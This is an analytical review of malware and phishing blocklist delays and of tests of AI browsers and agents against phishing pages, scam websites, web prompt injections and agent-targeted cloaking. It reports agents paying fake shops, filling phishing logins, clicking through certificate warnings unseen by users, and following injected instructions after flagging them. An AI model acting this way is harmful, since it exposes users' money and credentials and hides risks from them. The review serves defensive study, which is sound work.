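The best-known public record of addresses that distribute malware is URLhaus, which the Swiss non-profit abuse.ch runs with Spamhaus. Volunteers report the addresses. According to SC Magazine, URLhaus then downloads and analyses the file at each one, and passes its findings to antivirus companies and blocklist operators, including Google Safe Browsing. It also notifies the hosting company. As with the APWG's phishing feed, any measurement that starts from URLhaus leaves out the time before somebody found the address.

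Early results showed that most hosting companies were slow to act. In October 2018, abuse.ch (2018) reported that it had notified more than 600 of them in two months. Only 104 (16%) reacted within six hours on average, and 13 (2%) within an hour. These are percentages of companies, not of malware sites, so a company hosting one site counts as much as a company hosting thousands.

SecurityWeek reported that the average malware site stayed active for 8 days, 10 hours and 24 minutes in January 2019. That is almost four times the mean lifespan of the phishing pages in *7 Days Later*, though the figures are years apart. SecurityWeek gave no median, so a typical malware site may have disappeared much sooner.

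The average could also be too low. URLhaus received about 300 new sites a day and counted 4,000 to 5,000 active ones at any time. If those figures were steady, sites would have to last 13 to 17 days on average. The difference may be because submissions had risen well above 300 a day by then, or because the reported average covered only sites that had already gone offline, which would leave out the most persistent ones.

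There is no good recent figure to replace it. URLhaus used to publish takedown statistics and a comparison of blocklists, but abuse.ch's *Statistics* page now carries only a notice that the figures are unavailable. According to a forum copy of the page by Gandalf_The_Grey, *URLhaus by abuse.ch : Statistics*, the comparison considered only active malware sites, so a blocklist got no credit for listing a site after it had gone offline, unlike in *7 Days Later*.

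abuse.ch's *The Impact of Your Contributions* (2024) reports later totals of 3.2 million malware sites shared, 3.18 million taken down and 4.12 million takedown notices sent. So nearly every site eventually went offline, but the totals don't show how long that took or how many went offline because the attackers abandoned them.

abuse.ch's *URLhaus Database* still provides individual records. One domain was first listed there in February 2026, 141 days after its registration, and hosted 11 malware addresses, all now offline. Six of the nine blocklists and filtering services in the record blocked the domain. SURBL, which receives URLhaus reports, was one of the three that did not. It had probably received a report of the domain, and may have decided not to list it or removed it once the malware was gone.

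Taking down a download page does not always remove the file. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) studied malicious modules (reusable packages of code) for the programming language Go. Developers can download these through a proxy, a server that keeps its own copies. In 390 cases, the proxy still supplied a malicious module after its page on the code-hosting site GitHub disappeared. Measuring lifespan by the GitHub page alone would underestimate how long these modules remained available.

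### When a file counts as detected

VirusTotal, the source of the 2026 domain counts in the previous section, runs each submitted file through more than 70 engines from different security companies and reports each engine's verdict. Researchers have to decide how many engines must flag a file for it to count as malicious.

The number of engines required to count a file as detected can change the date of first detection by weeks. Suppose one engine flags a new file on 1 June and withdraws its verdict the next day. Five engines flag the file on 5 June, and the twentieth does so on 25 June. The file's first detection is 1 June if one engine is enough, 5 June if the threshold is five, and 25 June if it is twenty.

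*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) examined how often verdicts change. The researchers followed 14,423 Windows program files that users first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. About half of the files had been flagged by at least one engine that day, and the rest by none. The researchers had VirusTotal rescan every file daily for 13 months and analysed the verdicts of 65 engines.

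| Engines that must agree | Files always judged harmless | Files always judged malicious | Files whose overall verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% | 49.0% | 41.6% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 48.6% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 53.3% | 16.4% | 30.2% |

Requiring a second engine removed almost all of the instability, because most changes were brief. Of the 2.57 million times an engine changed its verdict, 68% were part of a reversal in which the engine switched back at the next daily scan. Engine updates accounted for about two-thirds of all changes. In another 15%, the same version of an engine gave different answers on consecutive days, and the researchers could not explain why.

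Earlier research nevertheless most often used a threshold of one. Zhu and colleagues found it in 50 of the 93 papers that described how they combined verdicts. A "first detection" in those papers could be one engine's mistake that disappeared the next day.

A stable verdict can still be wrong, and engines that agree may not have reached their verdicts independently. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines with nearly identical verdicts, so five matching verdicts may reflect only two or three independent judgements. The five-scanner rule in Mashood and Nabeel's domain study could have the same weakness, although scanners for web addresses don't always behave like those for files.

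The dates can also be late. *Maat* (2020), a study of Android apps, reports that VirusTotal rescanned stored apps only when a user requested it. If an engine learned to recognise an app on Tuesday but nobody requested a scan until Friday, the record would show Friday. *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2019) found that, for web addresses, VirusTotal did not immediately show new results even after a scan. *Maat* also found that the accuracy of any fixed threshold shifted noticeably within four months.

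#### A newer measurement

*Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (Haq, Abhishta and colleagues, 2024) tracked VirusTotal's daily verdicts on 1,500 recent malware files for 90 days. The files came from MalwareBazaar, abuse.ch's platform for sharing malware samples. On the first day, about 64% of VirusTotal's engines flagged a file on average. This rose to almost 69% over the first 30 days and then barely changed.

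The study does not show whether most engines recognise new malware at once, because the files were already at least four days old when it began, and some were eleven. Volunteers had submitted them between 10 and 17 November 2023, and the researchers began collecting verdicts on 21 November. The study therefore misses the first hours, when a new file is probably least likely to be recognised. It also includes only files that somebody had already identified as malware.

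The levelling-off after 30 days is uncertain too. Haq and colleagues say they retrieved VirusTotal's results each day, but don't mention requesting new scans. If VirusTotal sometimes returned an old result, their data would miss some later improvements.

Most people rely on one antivirus product, so the differences between engines matter more to them than the average detection rate. In a larger set of 635,478 samples, nine of 87 engines detected more than 95% of the 20 most common malware families on average, while the median engine detected 72%. Some families were much harder to recognise. On average, only 39% of engines flagged samples of sload, one of the most common families.

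Haq and colleagues also simulated combining several randomly chosen engines, and found that most of the benefit came from the first three to seven. They counted a file as detected if any one engine flagged it, the same threshold that Zhu and colleagues found so unstable. Because the sample contained only supposed malware, the simulation could not measure how many harmless files the extra engines would block.

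### From the first tweet to a listing

How long an address goes unreported is hard to measure, but the time of a public post linking to it gives a starting point. Bell, Paterson and Cavallaro (2019), in *Catch Me (On Time) If You Can*, collected more than 182 million tweets containing links in October and November 2017. They followed redirects and checked the addresses against Google Safe Browsing, OpenPhish and PhishTank. Only nine addresses appeared on OpenPhish or PhishTank, so the results are almost entirely about Google Safe Browsing.

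For each address, the researchers measured the delay between the first tweet they had collected containing it and its appearance on Google's list. The table covers addresses that Google listed within a month before or after that tweet. "Social engineering" is Google's category for phishing and other deceptive pages.

| Category and month | Addresses | Approximate median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, October | 718 | 11 days |
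| Malware, November | 543 | 8.5 days |
| Social engineering, October | 3,273 | 7 days |
| Social engineering, November | 930 | Just over 0 days |

The medians in the table include addresses that Google had listed before the first tweet, which count as negative delays. The typical wait for addresses still unlisted at the first tweet was therefore longer than these medians.

Bell and colleagues conclude that Google caught most phishing and malware addresses within six hours, but their own medians for malware contradict this. The six-hour pattern comes from social engineering addresses, and in October it appears only after the researchers remove the seven most common domains. They suggest that malware took longer to catch because Google needs to be more certain before it accuses a site of harming computers.

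Two domains supplied 380 of the 718 malware addresses in October, or 53% (the paper gives 39%). One had a median delay of about 19.5 days and the other had a median delay of just over zero, so the overall median is a poor guide to how quickly Google lists a typical malware site.

The one-month limit also excluded more than half of the 2,617 tweeted malware addresses that Google listed at some point during the experiment. Some of those excluded had been on the list long before anyone tweeted them. Others may have taken more than a month to be listed, but the results cannot include delays that long. The results also omit addresses that Google never listed, so the study cannot measure coverage.

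The tweets included 96 malware links shortened with Bitly, a service that counts clicks, and these links had received 255,643 clicks in total. Some of those clicks may have come after Google added the address to its blocklist, when a browser could have blocked the page.

Clicks measure exposure far better than follower counts. Bell and colleagues report that seven social engineering domains reached accounts with a combined 131 million followers. Yet when an account with 3.7 million followers tweeted one dangerous link, the link received 276 clicks that week. Google took 18 days to list it, while Bitly seems to have blocked it much sooner.

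### How little threat feeds overlap

Companies can also buy or download threat feeds, which list known malicious addresses, domains and files. *Reading the Tea leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) calls the premise behind these feeds entirely reasonable, since people who know about current threats may be better able to stop future attacks. A feed works well only if it includes a good share of the threats and receives them early.

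*A different cup of TI?*, a 2020 study of paid threat intelligence feeds by Bouwman and colleagues, casts doubt on the feeds' coverage and speed. Two vendors' feeds had few entries in common, and those entries appeared in one feed an average of a month after the other. The small overlap may mean that the vendors watch different attackers, in which case buying both feeds would add a lot of protection. But the feeds would have shared many more entries if each vendor had found most of the threats. The one-month delay is a mean for only the few shared entries.

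Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds. Poor coverage bothered them less than the researchers had expected, because they mainly wanted to save their analysts' time. Vendors may therefore have little commercial reason to improve coverage.

### Browser tests for malware

Browsers have done much better against malware in independent tests than the Twitter study might suggest. NSS Labs, a security testing company, tested browsers against 1,065 malware samples over 34 days for its *Web Browser Security Comparative Test Report* (2020). gHacks' *Cyber Ratings report* gives the results of a similar comparison run by the non-profit CyberRatings in 2021.

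| Browser | Malware blocked, NSS Labs 2020 | Malware blocked, CyberRatings 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| Chrome | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| Firefox | 86.1% | 81.8% |
| Opera | 5.6% | Not in the published comparison |

These are averages over the whole test. NSS Labs ran 32,267 checks per browser, about 30 per sample, so a browser that missed a sample on the first check but blocked it on every later one would still score about 97% for it. The first-hour figures measure delay better. In the CyberRatings test, Edge blocked 97.7% of malware in the first hour and 97.9% after seven days, according to Geeks.fyi's *Cyber Ratings report*. NSS Labs gives Edge a "zero-hour" rate of 96.7%.

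On these figures, Edge's users lost almost no protection while waiting for malware to be listed. One possible reason is that a browser can block any program that few people have downloaded, without first establishing that it is malicious. That would also block some harmless new programs, which a block rate does not count. The first hour also begins when the testers start checking a sample, and the malware may already have been spreading for days by then.

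It is not clear who paid for either test. NSS Labs calls its test independent, but Microsoft, whose browser ranked first, hosts a copy of the report.

Both tests also predate Chrome's live checks, and newer comparisons don't replace them. AV-Comparatives' November 2025 browser test covered only phishing. Its *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2025* (2025) used 212 malicious addresses, some leading directly to malware and others attacking the browser through a security flaw, but it tested security products with every protection feature switched on. A product could succeed by blocking the address, recognising the file or stopping the program after it started, so its score doesn't show how quickly anyone had listed the address.

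## Tests of AI browsers on phishing pages

AI browsers can open a phishing page for two reasons. The browser may check a blocklist that doesn't include the page yet, and may never include it. Or it may not check a blocklist at all, so it opens even pages that have been listed for months. Once the page is open, the agent can still recognise the fraud and stop. Tests of AI browsers measure different parts of this process, and some press coverage doesn't distinguish between them.

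### Guardio's fake shop and bank page

Guardio's *Scamlexity*, published in August 2025, was an early test, mainly of Perplexity's Comet, using scams designed for people. Guardio sells protection against online scams, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

In the first test, Guardio used an AI website builder to create a fake Walmart shop from a single prompt, then opened the shop in Comet and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, the agent added the watch to the cart, filled in the address and card details saved in the browser, and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. In others, it treated the shop as suspicious and refused, or asked the user to finish the checkout. Guardio doesn't report how many runs there were or how many ended each way, so the test doesn't show how often Comet would buy from a fake shop.

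iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* reports that when its reporters tried Comet, it would fill a cart but would not enter payment details. That is compatible with Guardio's mixed results. The set-up may also have made the agent less careful. The user had already opened the shop before asking for the watch, which an agent could take as a sign that the user had chosen the shop.

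The second test began with an email supposedly from a Wells Fargo investment manager, sent from a new ProtonMail address. The email linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days. Comet marked the email as a task from the bank, opened the link without checking it, then asked the user to log in and helped fill in the form. The user never saw the sender's address, which might have revealed the scam.

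Guardio reports that Safe Browsing was active in Comet and blocked neither page. The shop result is almost no evidence of how quickly Google lists phishing pages. The researchers had only just made the site and don't mention reporting it to anyone, so Google had little chance to find it. The bank page is better evidence of a delay, since Google had apparently had days to add it. But it is only one page, and the researchers may have chosen it because it was unlisted.

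### LayerX's comparison of browsers

LayerX, which sells a security add-on for browsers, ran a larger test later in 2025. It took the 100 most recent phishing pages from public sources such as OpenPhish and PhishTank and checked whether five browsers would open them. After OpenAI released Atlas that October, LayerX tested it on 103 malicious pages.

| Browser | Pages tested | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
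| Edge | 100 | 54% |
| Chrome | 100 | 47% |
| Dia | 100 | 46% |
| Comet | 100 | 7% |
| Genspark | 100 | 7% |
| Atlas | 103 | 6% |

Dia, Comet and Genspark are all AI browsers built on Chromium, like Chrome, but their results were very different. Dia agreed with Chrome on 97% of the pages, and LayerX attributes the other 3% to Google updating its list between tests. Adding AI to a browser evidently doesn't have to weaken its protection.

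Comet and Genspark blocked seven pages each, but only because of faulty security certificates or similar connection errors. Neither showed any blocklist warnings. Comet's settings page nevertheless showed Safe Browsing as on, which may be why Guardio thought it was active.

The gap between Chrome and Comet therefore comes mostly from Comet not making full use of Google's list. If Comet had used the list as fully as Dia did, it would have blocked about 47 pages instead of seven. The other 53 would still have opened, as they did in Chrome, because Google had not yet listed them.

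A second list would have helped a little. Edge, which uses Microsoft's list, blocked about 14 pages that Chrome missed, and Chrome blocked about six that Edge missed. A browser that consulted both lists would have blocked roughly 60 of the 100 pages. (With so few pages, Edge's lead over Chrome could be due to chance, but the gap between Chrome and Comet is far too large for that.)

LayerX says Comet and Genspark users are up to 85% more exposed than users of the other browsers, which misstates its own result. Comet blocked 85% fewer pages than Chrome, but it let through 75% more (93 compared with 53). The claim that Atlas users are "nearly 90% more vulnerable" has the same flaw. Atlas let through 78% more pages than Chrome and about twice as many as Edge.

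LayerX doesn't say whether it tested Atlas on the same pages as the other browsers, so the comparison with Chrome is only approximate. Neither write-up gives the age of the pages or the number of harmless pages that each browser blocked. LayerX claims 98% accuracy for its own product, but again gives no figure for false alarms.

Chrome's 47% is probably higher than its coverage of phishing pages in general, because the main comparison used only pages that someone had already reported. LayerX tested only whether the browser opened a page. An agent might still have refused to enter a password on some of the 93 pages that Comet let through.

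### A page that is always on the list

Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, tested more directly whether web agents use a blocklist at all. Google keeps a harmless page on its Safe Browsing list so that developers can check whether warnings work. The researchers asked eight web agents to open and summarise this page. Because the page was already listed, a delay in updating the list could not explain a missing warning.

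Six of the eight gave no warning: Comet, ChatGPT Agent, Amazon's Nova Act, Google's Project Mariner, Director and Browser Use. Even Project Mariner did not use Google's list. The other two, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Claude Computer Use, showed a warning because they ran in ordinary copies of Chrome and Firefox, which have built-in protection. The test covered only one page, but it supports LayerX's conclusion about Comet and suggests that the problem was common.

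Even when the browser shows a warning, an agent may ignore it. In another test, Ukani and colleagues put a page on a site whose security certificate browsers don't trust. Three agents refused to open it and two asked the user what to do. Browser Use, running on one of Anthropic's Claude models, clicked through the browser's warning to finish its task. Unlike a person who clicks through a warning, the agent's user may never know there was one. A safer design takes the decision away from the model. Brave, for example, bars its agent from any site that Safe Browsing flags, according to CyberInsider.

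### The browser makers' replies

Ukani and colleagues told the developers about the missing warnings in October 2025. Perplexity had fixed Comet by 2 December. Amazon paid a reward for the report on Nova Act, and Google gave the report on Project Mariner its second-highest priority, but both companies were still investigating in November. OpenAI dismissed the report on ChatGPT Agent, which runs in a browser on OpenAI's servers and is a separate product from Atlas. Director's developers also dismissed the report on their product, and Browser Use did not respond.

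Perplexity had not publicly answered Guardio's findings when CyberInsider covered them. OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered LayerX's phishing figures either. According to Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025), OpenAI did describe some general limits on Atlas's agent, which could not download files or use saved autofill data. The autofill limit should prevent the kind of purchase that Comet made in the fake shop, but it doesn't affect how many phishing pages Atlas opens.

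These scores are now mostly out of date. OpenAI has since deprecated Atlas, according to a notice on its *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), and LayerX tested Comet before Perplexity's fix. No one seems to have published a retest of Comet on a large set of ordinary phishing pages. AV-Comparatives' November 2025 test covered six browsers, but none of the AI browsers that LayerX had tested. Guardio tested Comet again in 2026 and tricked it in under four minutes, according to NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam*, but it used pages adapted to the agent.

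### Whether a model can recognise a malicious address

When no blocklist stops a page, the language model might still detect something wrong with its address. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12 models in *MalURLBench*. They took malicious websites from public lists and disguised their addresses, keeping the registered domain and changing only the parts that a site's owner can choose freely. Some disguises included the name of a well-known site, and others added reassuring words.

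The model received a short message recommending the link, for example as a parcel-tracking page, and had to decide whether to accept it. The model did not see the page. The researchers also told it to look out for attacks. The ten scenarios covered everyday tasks such as shopping, job searches and checking the weather.

The models accepted between 32.9% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 99.9% (Mixtral 8x7B) of the disguised addresses. GPT-4o accepted about 38%, while the smaller GPT-4o mini accepted about 90%. Reassuring words worked more often than imitating a known site (71.5% against 60.9%), perhaps because the training data included the real addresses of well-known sites.

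The lower rates partly reflect revisions the researchers made during the test. When a model accepted 10% or less of the addresses in a scenario, they used another model to revise the disguises until they worked better. On the original disguises, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 14% on average, less than half the published figure. The revised rates may be a fair estimate for an attacker who can practise on the same model, but they overstate the danger from untuned disguises. The disguises for Mixtral needed no revision because it accepted nearly every address from the start.

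Another problem is that some messages called the link "official" or "trusted", so a model could accept it because of that label, even if it would have rejected the address alone. The test also included no harmless addresses, so a model that rejected every link would have got a perfect score while being useless as a web agent. Kong and colleagues trained a small filter model, URLGuard, to catch these addresses. It cut acceptance by an average of 81 percentage points, but they don't report how many legitimate addresses it rejected.

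The full benchmark has 61,845 disguised addresses, but the main evaluation built its addresses from only 21 malicious websites and repeated each input five times. All 12 models are also old by late-2026 standards, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents.

A blocklist can handle this kind of disguise much better than a model, because a listing for a whole domain still applies however the rest of the address changes. The model's judgement matters when the domain isn't listed or the browser isn't checking a list.

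### Newer models on complete scam websites

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide more current evidence of what agents do once a page is open. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites as safe local copies and gave a simple agent ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental or downloading a program. They ran the same agent with six recent models and counted it as deceived if it took the final step, such as paying or submitting a password.

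The overall deception rate across the six models was 22% (492 of 2,262 runs), ranging from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models completed at least 94% of the tasks on 53 legitimate websites, so those that avoided the scams did not do so by refusing every task.

The rate depended heavily on the type of scam:

| Type of scam | Share of runs in which the agent was deceived |
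|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 34% |
| Goods that never arrive | 31% |
| Subscription traps | 26% |
| Malicious downloads | 8% |
| Credential phishing | 7% |

Fake shops thus remain a serious problem for these agents, while pages that steal passwords deceive them much less often. Guardio's bank test is not quite comparable, because Comet handed the login page to the user, and Wu and colleagues would not have counted that as deception. But such handovers must have been very rare in their data, since nearly every credential phishing run ended with either deception or a warning to the user.

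Most failures seem to have occurred even though the models could recognise the scams. When the researchers asked directly whether a site was legitimate, the models identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them. In 45% of the runs where the agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned paying a private owner a deposit that the site said would not count towards the rental, and then paid it. Agents often justified such decisions by pointing to the user's request, as though asking for a booking meant accepting whatever terms the site imposed.

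Wu and colleagues tested three models with a one-sentence reminder that some websites may be scams. This reduced the rate of deception by 24 percentage points, eliminating nearly all of it, while the share of tasks completed on legitimate sites fell by three points. The reminder seems well worth using, although it might work less well on scams with subtler warning signs.

Hiding the web address raised the deception rate by only two points. Agents that can see the page apparently rely far more on its content than on its address. The high acceptance rates in *MalURLBench* may therefore matter less in practice.

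The deception rates could still be lower than they would be on real websites. Wu and colleagues made sure that every scam showed a sign of fraud before the final step, and for about half of the sites they had to add all such signs themselves. A real fake shop may look normal until the goods fail to arrive. The study also had no human participants, so the results don't show whether a person would have done better.

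Results on ordinary scams are also weak evidence of how agents will handle attacks designed for them. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, found that email agents could handle existing phishing emails safely but were vulnerable to messages adapted to their behaviour. Four of the nine agents they tested detected fewer than 10% of the phishing messages and complied with more than 45% of the malicious requests.

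## Pages written for AI agents: what web scans have found

The measurements so far concern pages that try to deceive people. Two 2026 studies instead searched large parts of the web for text aimed at AI systems, including indirect prompt injections. Neither checked whether a blocklist had caught the pages, but they give a good idea of what a blocklist operator would have to find.

### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

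In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections and looked for them in each page and in its headers, the technical details that a server sends with a page.

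A tutorial about prompt injection can contain the same phrases as an actual injection, so two reviewers grouped similar matches and judged whether the text was instructing a model or only discussing such instructions. They confirmed 12,075 of 27,860 matches (43%). They accepted every match in a header, because there is no reason to quote such a phrase there.

The confirmed instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The researchers added more from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. They had searched those two services for injection phrases, so only the Common Crawl figures help estimate how common injections are.

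Those figures are a lower bound, because the search missed unfamiliar wording, text inside images, pages behind a login and most injections in languages other than English. The search may also make injections look more alike than they are. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions were for the model to abandon its current task, but most of their search phrases were instructions of that kind.

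The number of sites also overstates how many people are doing this. Of the 2,042 hosts in the full dataset, 1,018 carried almost the same instruction, which may come from a single operator or a shared piece of software.

### Who placed the instructions, and why

In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 80.6% of the instructions. Another 17.6% were in material that others had posted on a platform, such as job adverts, and 1.8% were in comments and similar user contributions.

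The table shows the aims that the researchers inferred for the full dataset. An instruction can have more than one aim, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
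| Replace the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, which makes the web look more hostile than it probably is. The first two rows add up to 3,659 hosts, but the dataset has only 2,042, so at least 1,617 hosts appear in both. The typical case seems to be a site owner who doesn't want AI companies to copy the site and tries to make the copy useless. Most of the instructions target crawlers that collect data in bulk, but an agent working for a user may come across them by accident.

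Attempts to do serious harm were rare. Thirteen instructions sought secrets, and another 157 tried to make the AI system run commands, some of them destructive.

About 87% of the instructions were invisible to people. Most were in headers, metadata and other places browsers never display, where site owners have legitimate reasons to leave messages for software. The researchers confirmed only 236 (1.5%) as visible. They could not classify the rest, mostly because the text was gone when they checked.

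### Instructions that stay up for months

Khodayari and colleagues looked for earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. The archive had copies of 8,620 pages from a year before the crawl, and 65.8% of those copies already contained an injection. The share was 77.3% for copies from six months before the crawl and 93.1% for copies from three months before.

These percentages exaggerate how long injections last, because the sample includes only pages that still had one in October 2025. A page that gained an injection in January and lost it in March could not be included. Injections appeared less durable in the researchers' visibility check. When they reopened pages in January 2026, 34% of the instructions embedded in page content had gone, often because a job listing had closed or a form had changed. At that rate, half would be gone in about five months.

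That is still much longer than the median of five and a half hours for phishing pages in *7 Days Later*. A blocklist that took two days to list a page with an injection would usually have months left to protect agents from it. Coverage therefore matters much more than detection speed for these pages.

### How often models complied

To test whether the instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages with different injections. Each model received every page in four versions, for a total of 5,200 runs.

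| Version of the page | Model followed the injection | Run failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |

Overall, the models complied in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small models reading plain text complied most often, at 8%. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the other versions preserve clues that the text is hidden, whereas plain text makes it look like any other sentence on the page.

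Compliance was probably low partly because many of the failed runs involved pages too long for the model, so it couldn't have followed the instructions. An instruction in a header would also be missing from three of the four versions, and the paper doesn't say how many of the 100 were in headers. The plain-text figure is therefore the most informative one for instructions in the page itself.

In six runs, a model pointed out the injected instruction but still followed it, much like the *ScamWorld* agents that mentioned a risk and then paid.

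A model that only writes summaries can't send money or delete files, so this test doesn't show what an agent with those powers would do. A newer benchmark, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests agents on complete tasks. Injections replayed unchanged from real pages succeeded on only a few percent of those tasks. In *ScamWorld*, ordinary scam websites with no injection deceived agents in 22% of runs. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but scams made for people currently look like the bigger danger to agents.

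### Other counts and clearly malicious cases

*BrowseSafe++*, a project led by Perplexity, also suggests that agents encounter more injections than the keyword search implies. The researchers started with about 1.09 million suspicious pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three language models classified 58,036 of them as containing a real attempt to redirect the agent, about five times as many pages as Khodayari and colleagues found.

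The researchers don't report how many pages the agent read in total, so the count of 58,036 can't be converted to a rate. The count could also include many mistakes. GPT-5.5, one of the three models that voted on the pages, wrongly flagged about a fifth of the harmless pages in the team's later tests. Each model voted twice, and a page needed four of the six votes to be counted, which should remove many errors. But if the combined vote were wrong about just 2% of harmless pages, about 20,000 of the 58,036 would be mistakes.

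Other scans also suggest that attacks are still uncommon. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined 217 million crawled responses for Signals Corps, which sells security for AI agents. The scan found 7,959 sites sending headers aimed at AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. The company also checked llms.txt files, where site owners can leave guidance for AI systems, on 113,457 sites and found two attempts.

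Google searched several editions of Common Crawl and reported in April 2026 that most injections were pranks, harmless guidance for AI systems, attempts to influence their recommendations, or attempts to keep them away. The few malicious ones were crude, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the counts, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

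Some injections are plainly criminal. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement with 24 attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an injection fooling a working ad-review system. Other pages carried injections meant to make agents send money, in one case $5,000. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

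Unit 42 used its company's security data, and the mix of aims it found looks more dangerous. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of its cases, whereas attempts to run commands of any kind made up only 1% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found. Unit 42 doesn't give the number of cases, and it rates an injection by the damage it could do if it worked, so some of that 14.2% may be jokes. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that a general crawl represents what attackers do.

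### Agent-targeted cloaking

A site can also show its message only to agents, a technique called agent-targeted cloaking. A person's browser gets a normal page, while an AI agent that identifies itself gets a different one at the same address. The user sees only the agent's answer and has no reason to suspect the difference.

In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray measured how often popular sites treat agents differently (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026). They started with a list of the 10,000 most popular domains and got usable results for 4,705 separate sites. On each site, they visited the homepage and up to two other pages, loading every page as Chrome and under 15 other identities. One of these was ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's software gives when it opens a page for a user. In the main comparison, they kept the software and network the same and changed almost nothing except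 the declared name.

#### Separating cloaking from ordinary changes

Two copies of a page can differ just because a headline or advertisement changed between visits. To account for this, Chen and colleagues visited each page as Chrome three times: once before visiting as the other identities, once after, and once at a random point in between.

The difference between the first and last Chrome copies shows how much the page changes on its own. Suppose it is 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent's copy differs from the closer of the two by 0.11, the excess over 0.08 is 0.03, which is below the study's threshold of 0.05. If it differs by 0.20, the excess is 0.12 and the researchers count the page as altered. In a second test, they looked for added text, which might be too short to change the overall score much.

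The researchers used the remaining Chrome visit to measure false alarms, since a site has no reason to treat the same browser differently. They used half of the sites to set thresholds so that this visit would look altered on at most 1% of sites, and the other half to check the thresholds. The false alarm rate was 0.9%.

Without this calibration, the study could not have reliably detected altered pages. A simple comparison flagged 7.2% of sites when Chrome visited again, almost as many as the 7.7% to 8.9% it flagged when the visitor gave the name of an AI system. With calibration, the method found 97% of the changes the researchers had planted in 1,480 test pages, though it missed more than half of the smallest deletions.

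#### Mostly refusals

| Declared identity | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the content |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Chrome again | 0.2% | 0.9% |

About a fifth of sites refused requests labelled ChatGPT-User. But the researchers were imitating OpenAI's software, and a site may block an imitation but allow the real software. Anthropic's actual page fetcher retrieved 77% of the pages that had refused their imitation. Sites blocked it on only 2% of those pages, and most of the other failures occurred because the fetcher itself refused to open the page. The figures in the table therefore probably overstate how often sites refuse agents from large companies.

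The 4.6% rate of altered content for ChatGPT-User is not a rate of deception, because sites also altered what they sent to an unknown bot 2.9% of the time, often by giving it a simpler version of the page. At most 1.7 percentage points of the ChatGPT-User rate seem specific to that name.

Only four sites served text that was addressed to AI systems and not sent to browsers. Three offered documentation for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, served AI systems a page with a bank's sponsored copy, which it didn't show to browsers or to a visitor calling itself Googlebot. This is a good reason to distrust an agent's account of a page, but the sponsored copy is advertising and has little in common with phishing.

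The researchers also searched the page copies served to agents for wording typical of text aimed at AI systems. They found it on 77 sites, 76 of which served the same text to browsers. A blocklist crawler posing as Chrome would therefore have received nearly all of it. On this evidence, cloaking is not yet the main obstacle to finding text written for agents.

The result is much weaker evidence about attackers. If one site in 10,000 were hiding a malicious injection in this way, a random sample of 4,705 would probably contain none. An attacker also has little reason to own one of the world's most popular sites. And a site could show its altered page only to visitors it has verified as a company's real agent. The researchers could check this for only one company and 326 pages. Common Crawl's data wouldn't reveal these injections either, because a site that shows them only to agents would give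 its crawler a clean copy.

### Why blocklists might not list these pages

The two large scans did not start from known attack sites, so their evidence that malicious injections are rare applies to the web in general. A blocklist operator would face several difficulties in finding the pages with malicious injections, even though the pages stay up long enough to list.

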